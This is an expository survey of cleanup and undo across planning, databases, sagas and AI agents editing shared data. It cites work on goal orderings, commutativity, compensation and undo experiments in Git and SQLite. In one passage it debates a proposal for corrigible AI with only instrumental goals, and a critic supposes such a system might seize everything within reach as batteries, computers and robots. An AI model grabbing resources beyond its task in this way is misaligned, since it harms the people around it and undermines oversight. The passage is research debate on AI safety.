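None of the four measures was useful, because for almost every value of each one, the average distance to the solution was within about 10% of 8.76 moves. The states that looked closest to solved were actually slightly further from the solution than average. An observer who counts finished subgoals therefore can't tell how far along the solver is, and may mistake a necessary step for damage.

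Korf got around this with *macros*, fixed sequences of moves that the solver treats as single actions. A macro may break subgoals already achieved, but it restores all of them before it ends and achieves one more. The solver looks up each macro in a table, based on which subgoal comes next and where the relevant piece is.

A sliding puzzle with eight tiles in a three-by-three frame shows how this works. Suppose the first subgoal, an empty space in the centre, already holds, and tile 1 is in the middle of the top row but belongs in the top left corner. The macro has four moves:

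1. The tile to the left of the centre slides right, which fills the centre and breaks the first subgoal.
2. The tile in the top left corner slides down.
3. Tile 1 slides left into the corner.
4. The tile in the centre slides up, and the centre is empty again.

The macro disturbs the centre for three moves, but its designer planned the cleanup in advance. It also works wherever the unplaced tiles are, so the solver doesn't need to improvise.

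With 75 macros, Korf's program could solve the 2×2×2 cube from any state in 27 moves on average, about three times the shortest possible. For the 3×3×3 cube it needed 238 macros and about 86 moves. The extra moves come from repeatedly taking apart and rebuilding what was already done. Using macros also relies on the program being allowed to break a subgoal temporarily. In the sliding puzzle, for example, no tile could move if the centre had to stay empty at all times.

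### Cleanup as the last subgoal

Korf wrote about puzzles, but an inference about cleaning up follows from the same definitions. Treat "restore the surroundings" as one more subgoal and put it last. Let $s$ be the state before the task, $t$ the state in which the task ends, $G$ the goal of the task, and $V$ the facts that should be the same afterwards as before. Cleaning up last works from $t$ if some sequence $\pi$ of available actions leads to a state where

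$$\gamma(t,\pi)\cap V = s\cap V \quad\text{and}\quad G\subseteq\gamma(t,\pi).$$

In words, the surroundings are back as they were and the task is still done. If the result of the task has to last without interruption, $G$ must also hold after every step of the cleanup. Otherwise the agent can temporarily undo $G$ and then restore it, as a macro does. For instance, someone can take down a newly hung picture, fill an old nail hole behind it and hang it up again.

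The omelette passes this test because neither washing the pan nor buying another egg removes it. Washing and buying are commuting actions, which give the same result in either order. But if the omelette is still in the pan, washing would ruin it. The cook then needs an extra subgoal, "omelette on a plate", just as "C on the table" is needed in the Sussman anomaly. If there is no plate, the pan has to stay dirty until someone has eaten the omelette.

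This result differs from the earlier one about reversible actions. Cleaning up requires reversing the unwanted part of a change without reversing the part somebody wanted. In the two-action kitchen, no action can reverse frying, yet the cook can clean up after it. Reversible actions don't guarantee that cleanup is possible, either. Suppose someone steadies a wobbly table by putting a library book under one leg. Every step is easy to reverse, but returning the book to the library makes the table wobble again. The book under the leg is both the mess and the task's result, so the only remedy is to do the task differently, for example with a piece of cardboard.

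Builders can usually take down the scaffolding around a finished house without damaging the house, because the walls don't rest on it. But some of the other cleanup depends on the scaffolding. If there is rubble in the gutter, or if removing the scaffolding's anchors leaves holes in the wall, the workers should deal with these on the way down, while they can still reach them. The order is stricter for a masonry arch. The arch rests on a temporary wooden frame until the last stone is in place and would collapse if the frame were removed early, so this cleanup has to come last.

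Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, define exactly when one subgoal should come before another. By their definitions, cleanup has a *forced ordering* before the task if no plan can achieve the cleanup from any state in which the agent has just finished the task without cleaning up. For example, the lens cap must come off a space telescope before launch if nobody can reach the telescope afterwards. The ordering is *reasonable* if every plan that achieves the cleanup from such a state has to undo the task at least temporarily. For example, an electrician who closes a wall with a screwdriver inside has to reopen the wall to get the screwdriver back.

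Deciding whether either ordering holds is PSPACE-hard, so in general it is at least as hard as planning. Koehler and Hoffmann therefore use a quick test that misses some reasonable orderings but never reports a false one. They first find the facts that can never be true together with the finished subgoal. They then check every action that could achieve the other subgoal. If each action either undoes the finished subgoal or requires one of those facts, the other subgoal should come first. In the Sussman anomaly, putting B on C requires that nothing is on B, which can't be true while A is on B, so "B on C" should come before "A on B".

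An agent that follows this ordering can still put B on C too early, while C is on A. The ordering rules out only the cases where every way of finishing one subgoal blocks the other. When only some ways of finishing a task allow a cleanup, the agent has to choose one of them before it acts.

Weld and Etzioni's planner can fail if it chooses an action whose mess nothing can remove. They hadn't met this problem in the cases they investigated, and they gave two reasons for hoping it would be rare. First, most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, partly because people have added undo commands and dishwashers. Second, they conjectured that most cleanup goals are trivially serializable with respect to each other, at least for a partial-order planner. If both are true, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of things to clean up.

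Both reasons are plausible for compressed files and dirty countertops. But the conjecture covers only conflicts among cleanup goals, and the example of the book under the table leg involves a conflict between a cleanup goal and the task. The order of cleanup can also matter, as in the gutter example, where removing the scaffolding first makes it much harder to remove the rubble.

Weld and Etzioni's planner works out the cleanup before the task begins, so it can insert steps partway through. For example, it can plan to catch crumbs as they fall from the counter. An agent that first considers the crumbs when they are on the floor can only sweep them up. It has the same limitation as the rocket planner that can add steps only at the end.

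### Leaving things usable for others

So far the agent has known all of its subgoals. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell made an argument about subgoals that it doesn't know. Their example is someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. This baker wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But if the baker has run out of cocoa and goes to buy some, a melted oven or broken eggs would matter, because the baker still needs the oven and eggs for the cake. Getting cocoa is an *instrumental goal*, pursued only for the sake of another goal. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an instrumental goal carries an implicit constraint not to make the other subgoals much harder.

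In the next version of the example, the baker works in a restaurant, where the cake is itself an instrumental goal and the final goal is the restaurant's success. Nobody knows what customers will order tomorrow, so the baker should avoid wasting ingredients or ruining tools that any of a wide range of dishes might need. The baker also shares the kitchen with other cooks. After taking some eggs, the baker should put the rest back where the others expect them or say where they are, since searching for a missing box wastes time even if every egg is intact. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every dish, so a baker who cares about the restaurant would leave them available instead of grabbing them all, as someone who cared only about the cake might.

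If much the same constraints come up for many different final goals, an agent could respect them without knowing which final goal it serves. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest building AI systems that have only instrumental goals. They hope such a system would be *corrigible*, meaning it would let people correct it and wouldn't work against them. They offer this as a direction for research and haven't yet defined the constraints exactly. Other researchers have tried to get similar behaviour by penalizing an agent for making possible future tasks harder.

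One critic objected that the cooks all want the restaurant to succeed, which gives each of them a reason to help the others but no reason to help anyone else. On this view, an AI system with only instrumental goals might turn everything within reach into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost any purpose. Wentworth and Lorell's side replied that the system would do this only where it didn't interfere with other subgoals across a wide variety of final goals. That restraint helps those whose goals are among the ones that count, but another commenter noted that the rules of a good kitchen do little to keep it liveable for cockroaches.

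Another objection is that in war or law enforcement, one side's subgoals include spoiling the other's, so no plan can leave them all intact. Others in the discussion thought this mattered less for work such as research, where hardly anyone is trying to make the agent fail.

Another critic used the restaurant as a counterexample. A head chef who closes it for a renovation makes every other cook's subgoals impossible for weeks, but may still be doing what is best for the restaurant. Like one of Korf's macros, the renovation breaks subgoals for a time, then restores them and achieves something more. A strict rule against ever spoiling another subgoal would forbid the renovation and make Rubik's Cube unsolvable. A looser rule is easier to abuse. One commenter expected such constraints to be either too brittle to rely on or so strict that the agent can't act, unless it can ask someone when in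 doubt.

One proposal was to replace fixed prohibitions with internal prices. The price of an egg or a stretch of counter would depend on what others could do with it, so an agent could still take the last egg for a good enough reason. But some harms, such as damage to a reputation, are hard to price in advance. Wentworth and Lorell's side didn't insist on fixed prohibitions either, and saw the idea as finding natural property rights that suit many different goals.

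An agent that accepts constraints like these may be able to meet many of them by tidying up afterwards. A cook who dirties a pan makes nobody's work harder if the pan is clean and back on its hook before anyone needs it. The cleanup also mustn't use up something the others need, such as the last of the washing-up liquid. Tidying can't make up for using the last egg, unless the cook can buy another before somebody wants one.

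When future orders are unknown, the cook can only estimate the risk. Suppose orders that need the pan arrive at random, $\lambda$ per hour on average, and the pan stays dirty for $T$ hours. The chance that at least one arrives in the meantime is

$$1-e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If two orders an hour need the pan and it stays dirty for 15 minutes, the chance that some order has to wait is about 39%. Washing the pan within two minutes reduces the chance to about 6%. If the cook still takes 15 minutes but has a second pan, which stays in use once an order takes it, the chance is about 9%. So a kitchen with spare equipment can leave more of its cleaning until later than one where every pan is in demand.

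Unknown future subgoals also affect what kind of cleanup is good enough. In the STRIPS model, what an agent can achieve depends only on the current state. If a cleanup returns every shared fact to its earlier value, and the finished task doesn't interfere with anything else, every future subgoal is as achievable as it was before, even ones nobody has thought of. Compensating for a change instead of reversing it doesn't guarantee this. If a cast-iron pan breaks, a non-stick pan of the same price may be a good enough replacement for frying eggs, but not for a dish that has to go from the stove into a very hot oven.

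## When a late undo leaves other work intact

Resetting every shared fact to its earlier value is safe only if nobody has changed those facts since. A reversible action is guaranteed to be undoable only immediately afterwards. By the time someone notices a mistake, other people or programs may have changed the same account, file or kitchen.

Suppose a bank wrongly adds 100 to an account that holds 1,000, and the customer then deposits 50, which brings the balance to 1,150. If the bank restores the balance it saved before the error, the account goes back to 1,000 and the customer's 50 disappears. If it subtracts 100 instead, the account holds 1,050, as it would have without the error. Either method would have worked before the customer's deposit.

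The same mistake can happen in a database. A *transaction* is a group of updates that should either all take effect or have no effect, and it *commits* when its updates become final. *Commutativity-Based Concurrency Control for Abstract Data Types* (Weihl, 1988) describes two transactions, A and B, that change the same value. A saves the original value before changing it, and B then does the same with the value A wrote. If B commits and A later fails, the database restores the value A saved, which also erases B's committed update.

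### Commuting actions

Two actions $a$ and $b$ commute in a state $s$ if

$$\gamma(\gamma(s,a),b)=\gamma(\gamma(s,b),a).$$

Adding 100 and adding 50 commute whatever the balance is, which is why subtracting 100 worked. Setting the balance to 1,000 and adding 50 don't commute, because the result is 1,050 if the addition comes second and 1,000 if it comes first.

Whether two changes commute can depend on how a program makes them. Melliar-Smith and Moser (2007), in *Achieving Atomicity for Web Services Using Commutativity of Actions*, point out that adding to a number and subtracting from it can commute, while assigning it a value can't. Suppose a shop has 10 lamps and a clerk enters a sale of 3 by mistake. Another clerk then sells 2, so the computer shows 5. If the program recorded the mistaken sale by setting the stock to 7, undoing it sets the stock back to 10, which is wrong because the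 shop has only 8 lamps. If the program subtracted 3 instead, undoing the sale adds 3, which gives the correct count of 8.

Withdrawals are more complicated because a bank can refuse them. Suppose the account with 1,000 wrongly receives 100 and the customer then withdraws 1,050. Adding and subtracting give the same total in either order, but the bank would have refused this withdrawal if it had come first. Weihl therefore defines two kinds of commutativity:

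- Two actions *commute forward* if, from every state in which each is possible, both orders are possible and give the same result.
- Two actions *commute backward* if, from every state, the two orders either give the same result or are both impossible.

A deposit and a successful withdrawal commute forward but not backward. Two successful withdrawals commute backward, because an account that has covered both in one order could also have covered them in the other. They don't commute forward, because an account with 1,000 can cover either of two withdrawals of 600 but not both.

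A late undo needs the backward kind, because the later action has already happened and the question is whether it could have happened without the earlier one. It also needs it in only one direction. In *The Impact of Recovery on Concurrency Control* (Weihl, 1989), a later action can move ahead of an earlier one if, whenever it was possible straight after the earlier action, it would also have been possible straight before it, and nothing that happens afterwards could reveal the difference. For a bank account, this gives the following results:

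| Action to undo | Later action | Can the later action always move ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Another deposit | Yes |
| Deposit | Successful withdrawal | No, it may have needed the deposit |
| Deposit | Refused withdrawal | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Deposit | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Another successful withdrawal | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Refused withdrawal | No, the bank might have granted it |
| Either | Reading the balance | No, the reader would have seen a different number |

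Refusing a withdrawal or reading a balance doesn't change the account, but either can keep a later undo from repairing all the harm. If a mistaken withdrawal empties an account and the bank then refuses the customer's withdrawal, putting the money back doesn't give the customer the cash when it was needed. Someone who reads the wrong balance may also act on it.

Many databases write changes straight to the shared data and undo them if a transaction fails. Weihl proved that such a database can let transactions overlap and still get the right results exactly when it treats every pair marked "No" as a conflict. The later action in the pair then has to wait until the earlier transaction has committed or failed. This prevention makes cleanup possible, because it stops other transactions from building on a change that the database may still have to undo. But the waiting ends when the transaction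 commits, so it doesn't protect against an error that someone discovers the next day.

### Moving an action next to its undo

An undo that works straight after an action also works later if every action in between can move ahead of the one to be undone. Spelt and Even (2001), in *Compensation methods to support cooperative applications*, set out this argument for CoAct, a system of transactions for people who work together on the same data. Suppose the history so far is $b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4$, and $u$ is the undo for $b_2$. The argument has four steps:

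1. The actual history is $b_1\,b_2\,b_3\,b_4\,u$.
2. If $b_3$ can move ahead of $b_2$, then $b_1\,b_3\,b_2\,b_4\,u$ leads to the same final state.
3. If $b_4$ can also move ahead of $b_2$, then so does $b_1\,b_3\,b_4\,b_2\,u$.
4. Now $b_2$ and $u$ stand side by side and cancel, which leaves $b_1\,b_3\,b_4$.

The rearrangement is only part of the argument, so nobody has to repeat $b_3$ or $b_4$. It proves that the actual history ends in the same state as one in which $b_2$ never happened. Each additional later action adds one more swap.

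The later actions don't have to commute with each other, because their order relative to each other never changes. For example, creating a document and renaming it don't commute, but both commute with an agent's edit to some other document, so neither interferes with undoing that edit.

In CoAct, the database's designer has to supply an undo for each action and a list of which actions commute, and the argument fails if either is wrong. Spelt and Even used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that an undo cancels its action when nothing happens in between. Even this can be tricky, because in their example database the command that adds a link does nothing if the link is already there. An undo that always removed the link would sometimes delete one that somebody else had added earlier. The command therefore reports whether it added the link, and the undo removes the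 link only if the command added it.

A late undo can also work when the actions don't commute. For example, an agent might give a file the wrong name, and a colleague might then rename it correctly. The two renamings don't commute, but the agent's mistake no longer affects the name, so the right undo is to do nothing.

### When the undo has to change

Suppose that the bank pays 10% interest before it notices the wrong credit of 100. The balance is now

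$$(1{,}000+100)\times 1.1=1{,}210,$$

but without the error it would have been $1{,}000\times 1.1=1{,}100$. Subtracting 100 leaves 1,110, which is 10 too much, because the bank has also paid interest on its own mistake. The undo must be 110.

Adding 100 and multiplying by 1.1 don't commute, but they can change places if the amount changes too. For any balance $x$,

$$1.1\,(x+100)=1.1\,x+110.$$

A credit of 100 before the interest has the same effect as a credit of 110 after it, so subtracting 110 after the interest cancels the earlier credit.

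Edwards and Petricek (2025), in *Baseline*, describe a general procedure of this kind for data that several people edit. They want an undo to produce what "would have happened" if the mistaken operation had never occurred but all the later ones still had. Their program first finds the operation that would have reversed the mistake immediately after it was made. It then goes through the later operations in order, adjusting this inverse where necessary. If someone has since written a new value in the same place, the undo does nothing and the new value stays, as with the renamed file. The result is a new operation on the current data, so the program can send it to other users like any other change, without rewriting the history.

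In *Cassette-Editor* (2026), a media editor that people share with an AI agent, the agent can also reverse an earlier step by hand, looking up the old value and writing it into the current version. For example, it can move a title back to its earlier position and keep all the edits made since.

Another method is to undo everything back to the mistake and then redo the later actions. The bank would divide 1,210 by 1.1, subtract 100 and pay the interest again, which gives 1,100. This needs no algebra, but it works only if every later action can be undone and repeated. That is easy for an interest payment but not for a letter the customer has already read.

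Sometimes the right undo depends on details of the later action. If the bank pays interest only on accounts that hold at least 1,050, the customer would have earned no interest without the error, so the right balance is 1,000 and the bank has to subtract 210. It can't calculate that amount from the size of the credit and the interest rate alone.

It may also be unclear what counts as the same later action. If the interest payment was "pay 10%", the right balance is 1,100. If it was "pay 110", perhaps because a clerk typed in the amount, then repeating it without the earlier error gives 1,110, and subtracting 100 was right. A bank would choose the percentage because that is what it promised the customer, but nobody could tell from the sequence of balances alone which version is right. Edwards and Petricek accept that no one can objectively show that their rules for carrying operations forward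 are correct. They treat the rules as axioms that define what it means to do the same thing in a different state.

### Dependent actions and the domino effect

The interest payment is a *dependent action*, because it used the balance that the mistake had changed. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz proposed a test for compensation in such cases, which Colombo and Pace describe in their survey. Let $T$ be the transaction to be undone, $T'$ its compensation, and $D$ the transactions that depend on $T$, meaning those that use values $T$ can write. Write $H_X(s)$ for the final state when the transactions in $X$ run from state $s$. The compensation is *sound* if

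$$H_{T,\,T',\,D}(s)=H_{D}(s).$$

In other words, the dependent transactions lead to the same result as if $T$ had never run. Subtracting 110 after the interest payment gives that result, 1,100, but subtracting 100 gives 1,110.

The test assumes that the dependent transactions could have run without $T$, but sometimes they couldn't. In Colombo and Pace's example, one transfer moves 100 euros into account A and another moves 90 euros from A to account B. If A couldn't have covered the 90 euros without the first transfer, undoing the first means undoing the second too. If B's owner has already passed the money on, the bank may have to reverse that payment as well. Computer scientists have called this the *domino effect* since the 1970s.

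Saved copies can also set off a domino effect. Suppose Ann and Ben each work on a spreadsheet and sometimes send each other figures:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ann saves a copy |
| 10:00 | Ben saves a copy |
| 10:30 | Ben sends Ann a figure, which she uses |
| 11:00 | Ann saves a copy |
| 11:30 | Ann sends Ben a figure, which he uses |
| 12:00 | Ben saves a copy |

At 12:30 Ann finds a mistake that she made after 11:00, so she goes back to her 11:00 copy. This discards the work behind the figure she sent Ben at 11:30. Ben's 12:00 copy contains that figure, so he has to go back to his 10:00 copy. That discards the work behind his own 10:30 figure, which Ann's 11:00 copy contains. She then has to go back to her 9:00 copy, and both of them lose most of the morning's work.

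A *recovery line* is the most recent set of saved copies that fit together. Ann and Ben could have created one at 11:00 if Ben had also saved a copy then. Colombo and Pace also describe putting a boundary around a group of processes that share data, so that a failure inside doesn't affect anything outside. Two processes that interact without a shared recovery line can't both return to a consistent earlier state.

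Dependent actions may also happen outside the computer. A customer who sees 1,100 in the account may book a holiday that 1,000 wouldn't have covered. The bank can correct the balance, but the customer still has a holiday to pay for or cancel.

### Preventing dependence

Late undos would be easier if nobody built on a change before it was certain to stay. Reservations are one way to arrange this. In Melliar-Smith and Moser's scheme, a business first reserves what it will need, then uses only what it has reserved, and finally confirms or cancels. If an order reserves 3 of a shop's 10 lamps, other customers can buy only the remaining 7. Cancelling the order makes the 3 lamps available again, whatever the other customers have done. The reservation makes the later actions commute, so an undo for them is easy to write. But while the lamps are reserved, nobody else can buy them, even if the order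 eventually falls through, so the shop may want to set a time limit or charge a fee.

*Cassette-Editor* uses a stricter method. Once its agent starts working, only the agent can change the project until it finishes or pauses. This prevents people from building on the agent's half-finished work, but it also stops them from making their own edits.

Long waits are a particular problem for AI agents because an agent can take minutes or hours over a task that involves shared data. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, studied what happens when several agents change a live system without waiting for each other. In one test, a faulty update had left several services running the wrong version of a program. One agent had to find and repair these services, while another had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, running the same version as the original. The second agent read the version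 number before the first had repaired the service, and the first had listed the faulty services before the trial copy existed. As a result, the trial copy was left with the wrong version, though both agents reported success.

The two agents never changed the same service. The second agent's work depended on the first agent's only because the second had read something the first was about to change. Finding all the dependent actions therefore requires knowing who has read a file or service as well as who has changed it.

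CoAgent gives the agents a fixed order at the start and requires every reversible tool to prepare an undo before it acts. If a change arrives late, the system can undo the change that should have followed it, make the late change, and then redo the one it undid. It also tells an agent when something the agent has read has changed. The agent then judges whether this matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. In the example, the second agent needs one command to correct the trial copy. An agent can use a tool that has no undo only after all the agents ahead of it have finished.

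Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten tasks in which agents interfered with each other. Without coordination, agents passed only 13% of trials. With CoAgent, the results were within 5% of those from running the agents one at a time, and the work went 1.4 times as fast. The method relies on the agents' judgement, and in 5% of trials a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered. Other designs leave the problem unsolved. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents. It proposes detecting conflicts between them but doesn't specify how.

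### Experiments with files, Git and SQLite

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* tested several common ways of undoing an agent's changes after someone else had continued working. The tests were part of a larger study that sorts agents' actions by how far they can be undone.

For the tests on files, they used four versions of a text that differed only in their characters and line endings. They compared three methods:

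- putting back a saved copy of the whole file
- putting back the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit
- a *three-way merge*, which uses the saved copy to separate the agent's edit from later ones and removes only the agent's.

| Later edit by someone else | Saved copy | Saved copy if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the file (4 of 4) | Restored the file (4 of 4) | Restored the file (4 of 4) |
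| In a separate paragraph | Erased the later edit (4 of 4) | Did nothing (4 of 4) | Removed only the agent's edit (4 of 4) |
| On the same line | Erased the later edit (4 of 4) | Did nothing (4 of 4) | Did nothing (4 of 4) |

When a method did nothing, the later edit was safe, but a person still had to deal with the agent's edit. In the other 12 of the experiment's 48 observations, the system couldn't save a copy of the file beforehand, so it didn't let the agent edit it.

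These results fit the reordering argument, since edits to separate paragraphs commute and edits to the same line generally don't. But edits in separate places can still depend on each other. Lyu and colleagues point out that a merge that compares lines of text can produce a program that doesn't compile. Similarly, if an agent adds a paragraph that lists three options and a colleague then writes "the second option is best" further down, a merge can remove the list and leave the colleague's sentence referring to nothing.

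Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git, which stores successive versions of files as *commits*, and SQLite, a small database program. They tried 16 scenarios with two texts each, which gave 32 observations, and got the same results when they repeated all of them. Six of the scenarios included a later change by someone else:

- An agent made a commit and a colleague then made another. Going back by one commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. When the system first checked for later commits, it left the undo to a person and kept the colleague's commit.
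- An agent created a table in a database and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the row. Here too, checking first kept the row but left the agent's table in place.
- An agent changed a value in one row and someone else then changed a different row. Restoring the agent's row from its saved value left the other change intact.
- An agent changed a value and someone else then changed the same row. The undo found that the row had changed again and left the newer value alone.

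Some undos were incomplete even when nobody else had made any changes. Deleting a table with automatically numbered rows left an empty bookkeeping table behind. Undoing a commit that completed a merge brought back the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

The experiments were small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims about undoing, so the counts don't indicate how often undos fail in ordinary use. For example, the eight cases in which restoring a saved copy erased later edits are four variants of two situations. Also, no later change came between the check and the undo, when the check would have missed it. But a few examples are enough to show that an undo that works in isolation can destroy other people's work.

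Waghmare and Sufi also recommend checking both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes are still there. They show that comparing the result with the starting state is the wrong test once others have acted. Deleting the table with the new row would pass that test because it returned the database to its starting state, even though it destroyed somebody's work. A correct undo that restored one row and kept the change to another would fail.

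The two checks can be combined by comparing the result with what the later actions would have produced on their own. If $s$ is the starting state, $a$ the mistaken action, $\beta$ the later actions, $u$ the undo and $V$ the facts that matter, the undo succeeds if

$$\gamma(\gamma(\gamma(s,a),\beta),u)\cap V=\gamma(s,\beta)\cap V.$$

When nobody else has acted, $\beta$ is empty and this is the ordinary test for restoration. If some later actions would have been impossible without the mistake, the right-hand side is undefined, and somebody has to decide which of those actions to keep.

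## How a chain of steps is undone by compensation

Undoing a mistake is easier when nobody else can use the affected data until the task is finished. Databases usually ensure this with *locks*. A transaction locks each record it uses, other transactions wait, and if something fails, the database restores the old values before anyone has seen the new ones. Locks work well for updates that take a fraction of a second, but a task that involves a warehouse or a customer can take hours or days. If a shop sells 30 copies of a bestseller an hour and one order locks the stock record for two hours, about 60 other orders have to wait.

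Locks are also hard to arrange between organisations, such as a bookshop, a bank and a courier that each have their own database. The standard way to make all three databases commit together is two-phase commit. Each database confirms that it can complete its part, then waits for a coordinator's final decision. If the coordinator crashes in between, the databases that have confirmed can neither finish nor cancel. In *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992) proposed avoiding this blocking by using compensation and retries instead.

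Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, had already suggested splitting long tasks into shorter ones. A *saga* is a sequence of transactions $T_1,\dots,T_n$, each of which takes effect at once and then releases its locks, so that other people's transactions can run in between. Each step $T_i$ has a compensation $C_i$. The database guarantees that either the whole saga runs, or the part that ran is followed by its compensations in reverse order:

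$$T_1\,T_2\cdots T_n\qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1\,T_2\cdots T_j\;C_j\cdots C_2\,C_1,$$

where $T_{j+1}$ is the step that failed. Compensation itself was an older idea, which Colombo and Pace trace back to 1973. Garcia-Molina and Salem used it to stop long transactions from holding up short ones.

### A failed book order

In Colombo and Pace's example, an online bookshop handles an order in four steps. It takes the book out of stock, packs it, charges the customer and arranges a courier. Suppose the shop has three copies of a book, a customer with 100 in the bank orders one for 20, and no courier will deliver to the address.

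| Event | Stock count | Book | Customer's account | Compensations waiting, next one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order arrives | 3 | on the shelf | 100 | none |
| Shop reduces the stock count | 2 | on the shelf | 100 | restock |
| Shop packs the book | 2 | in a parcel | 100 | unpack, restock |
| Shop charges the customer | 2 | in a parcel | 80 | refund, unpack, restock |
| Courier booking fails | 2 | in a parcel | 80 | refund, unpack, restock |
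| Shop refunds the customer | 2 | in a parcel | 100 | unpack, restock |
| Shop unpacks the book | 2 | on the shelf | 100 | restock |
| Shop restocks and emails the customer | 3 | on the shelf | 100 | none |

*Precise Modelling of Compensating Business Transactions and its Application to BPEL* (Butler, Ferreira and Ng, 2005) describes the waiting compensations as a stack. Each step that succeeds adds its compensation to the top, and after a failure the program runs the compensations from the top down. If the whole order succeeds, the program discards the stack. A step that fails halfway adds no compensation, so each step has to clean up after its own partial failures. For example, if a packer drops the book in a puddle before finishing the parcel, no compensation covers the damage.

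Reverse order matters because each compensation is written for the state that its own step left behind. If the shop restocked before unpacking, it could sell a copy that was still taped up in a parcel, and if the unpacking then failed, the stock count would be wrong. In reverse order, the steps cancel from the inside out, as long as nobody else interferes:

$$T_1T_2T_3C_3C_2C_1\;\to\;T_1T_2C_2C_1\;\to\;T_1C_1\;\to\;\text{nothing}.$$

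In Colombo and Pace's version, the shop packs the book and charges the customer at the same time, so what it has to undo depends on timing. If the bank refuses the charge, the shop unpacks the book only if it has finished packing it.

Butler and colleagues describe a company that deliberately relies on compensation. It packs an order while it is still checking the customer's credit, because the check normally succeeds. If the check fails, the company stops packing, unpacks the order, cancels any courier it has booked, and then restocks. Checking first would avoid this work but delay every good order. Suppose the check takes 10 minutes, packing takes 20, and 2 customers in 100 fail. Packing during the check sends out 98 orders 10 minutes earlier. If each of the two bad orders takes 10 minutes to pack partway and 10 to unpack, the company wastes about 40 minutes of work.

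### What other people see in the meantime

Sagas give up *isolation*, the rule that nobody outside a transaction sees its intermediate results. While the failed book order was running, everyone else saw a stock count of 2. If the shop had had only one copy, another customer would have found it out of stock and might have bought it elsewhere, and restocking wouldn't bring that sale back. A program that orders new copies whenever the count falls to 2 would also have placed an order, and none of the saga's compensations would cancel that dependent action.

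The customer is exposed too, since the bank may refuse a rent payment of 90 that falls due between the charge and the refund.

Mehrotra and colleagues recognized that when executions are not atomic, designers need a separate criterion to ensure that transactions see consistent data. A saga alone guarantees only that either all its steps succeed or their compensations run.

### When undoing amounts to doing nothing

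Several groups of researchers have proved that compensation works, in the sense that a failed saga leaves no trace. The proofs show that perfect compensations for single steps add up to a perfect compensation for the whole. *Compensating CSP*, a notation for programs whose parts can run at the same time, makes this exact. Write $\textit{skip}$ for the program that does nothing, and $A;A'$ for a step followed by its compensation. If

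$$A;A'=\textit{skip}$$

for every step, and if compensations can change places with each other, then every run of the saga either succeeds or is equivalent to $\textit{skip}$.

Changing places is necessary because some steps run at the same time. The bookshop's program could run as "pack, charge, unpack, refund", where no step is next to its own compensation. Swapping the two compensations gives "pack, charge, refund, unpack", which cancels from the inside out, like the longer chain above.

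Caires and colleagues, whose work Colombo and Pace also describe, relax the requirement that a compensation restore the exact earlier state. It only has to restore an equivalent state, and the designer chooses the equivalence relation that determines which states count as the same for the purpose at hand. If every compensation does this, the saga behaves, up to that equivalence, either like its own successful run or like a program that reports an error and has no other effect.

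One way to judge whether compensation has undone a step is by what can still be observed. *Atomicity and Isolation for Transactional Processes* (Schuldt, Alonso and colleagues, 2002) defines a step and its compensation as *effect-free* if every other action, before or after them, returns the same result as it would have without them. A charge and its refund meet this definition only if nobody can look up the account's history.

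These results rest on three assumptions, and the bookshop strains all of them.

The proofs assume that each step has an inverse, but only to check that the compensations run in the right order. Colombo and Pace accept that perfect compensations are rare in practice. Adding one to the stock count reverses subtracting one, but unpacking a book doesn't bring back the paper and tape. The approach of Caires and colleagues lets the shop ignore a lost sheet of paper by treating the states before and after the loss as equivalent. But equivalence is transitive, which means that if one state is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, the first is equivalent to the third. A relation that always ignores the loss of one sheet therefore also ignores the loss of a thousand, and after enough failed orders the shop has nothing left to pack with. People who say that a small loss doesn't matter usually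 don't mean that any number of small losses doesn't matter, so an equivalence relation can't express what they mean.

*Compensations commute.* Refunding and unpacking commute, meaning the shop can do them in either order, as long as neither depends on the other. If the only copy of the customer's payment details were on an invoice inside the parcel, the shop would have to unpack first. Unpacking and restocking don't commute, but this causes no problem because the saga always runs them in the same order.

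The assumption that compensations never fail is the least realistic of the three. The customer may have closed the account before the refund arrives, and a courier can't cancel a collection that has already happened.

Some designers don't require compensation to restore an earlier state. Butler and colleagues give the example of a shop that charges a customer and then discovers that the book is out of print. The shop refunds the money and sends a letter of apology. The letter reverses nothing, but it is part of putting things right. Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas require each compensation to semantically undo its step, while Butler and colleagues allow any suitable response. This covers more cases, but the proof that everything cancels no longer applies.

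### Steps with no way back

Many tasks include a step that has no compensation at all. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues allowed such steps to share a transaction with compensatable ones, and Mehrotra and colleagues built transactions from steps that are either compensatable or retriable. Schuldt and colleagues define the kinds of step as follows:

- A step is *compensatable* if it has a compensation.
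- A step is a *pivot* if it has none.
- A step is *retriable* if it is sure to succeed after a finite number of attempts.

A retriable step can be either compensatable or a pivot. For example, a program can resend an email until it arrives, but can't take it back afterwards.

The best order for the steps follows from what can happen when one of them fails for good. If every completed step is compensatable, the saga can go back. Once it has completed a pivot, it can only go forward, and it is sure to reach the end only if all the remaining steps are retriable. A fixed chain of steps can therefore always end properly exactly when every step after its first pivot is retriable. Schuldt and colleagues call this property *guaranteed termination*. It determines where each step can go:

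| | Retriable | Might fail for good |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatable | Anywhere | Before every pivot |
| Pivot | After every step that might fail for good | After all the other steps that might fail for good; at most one such pivot |

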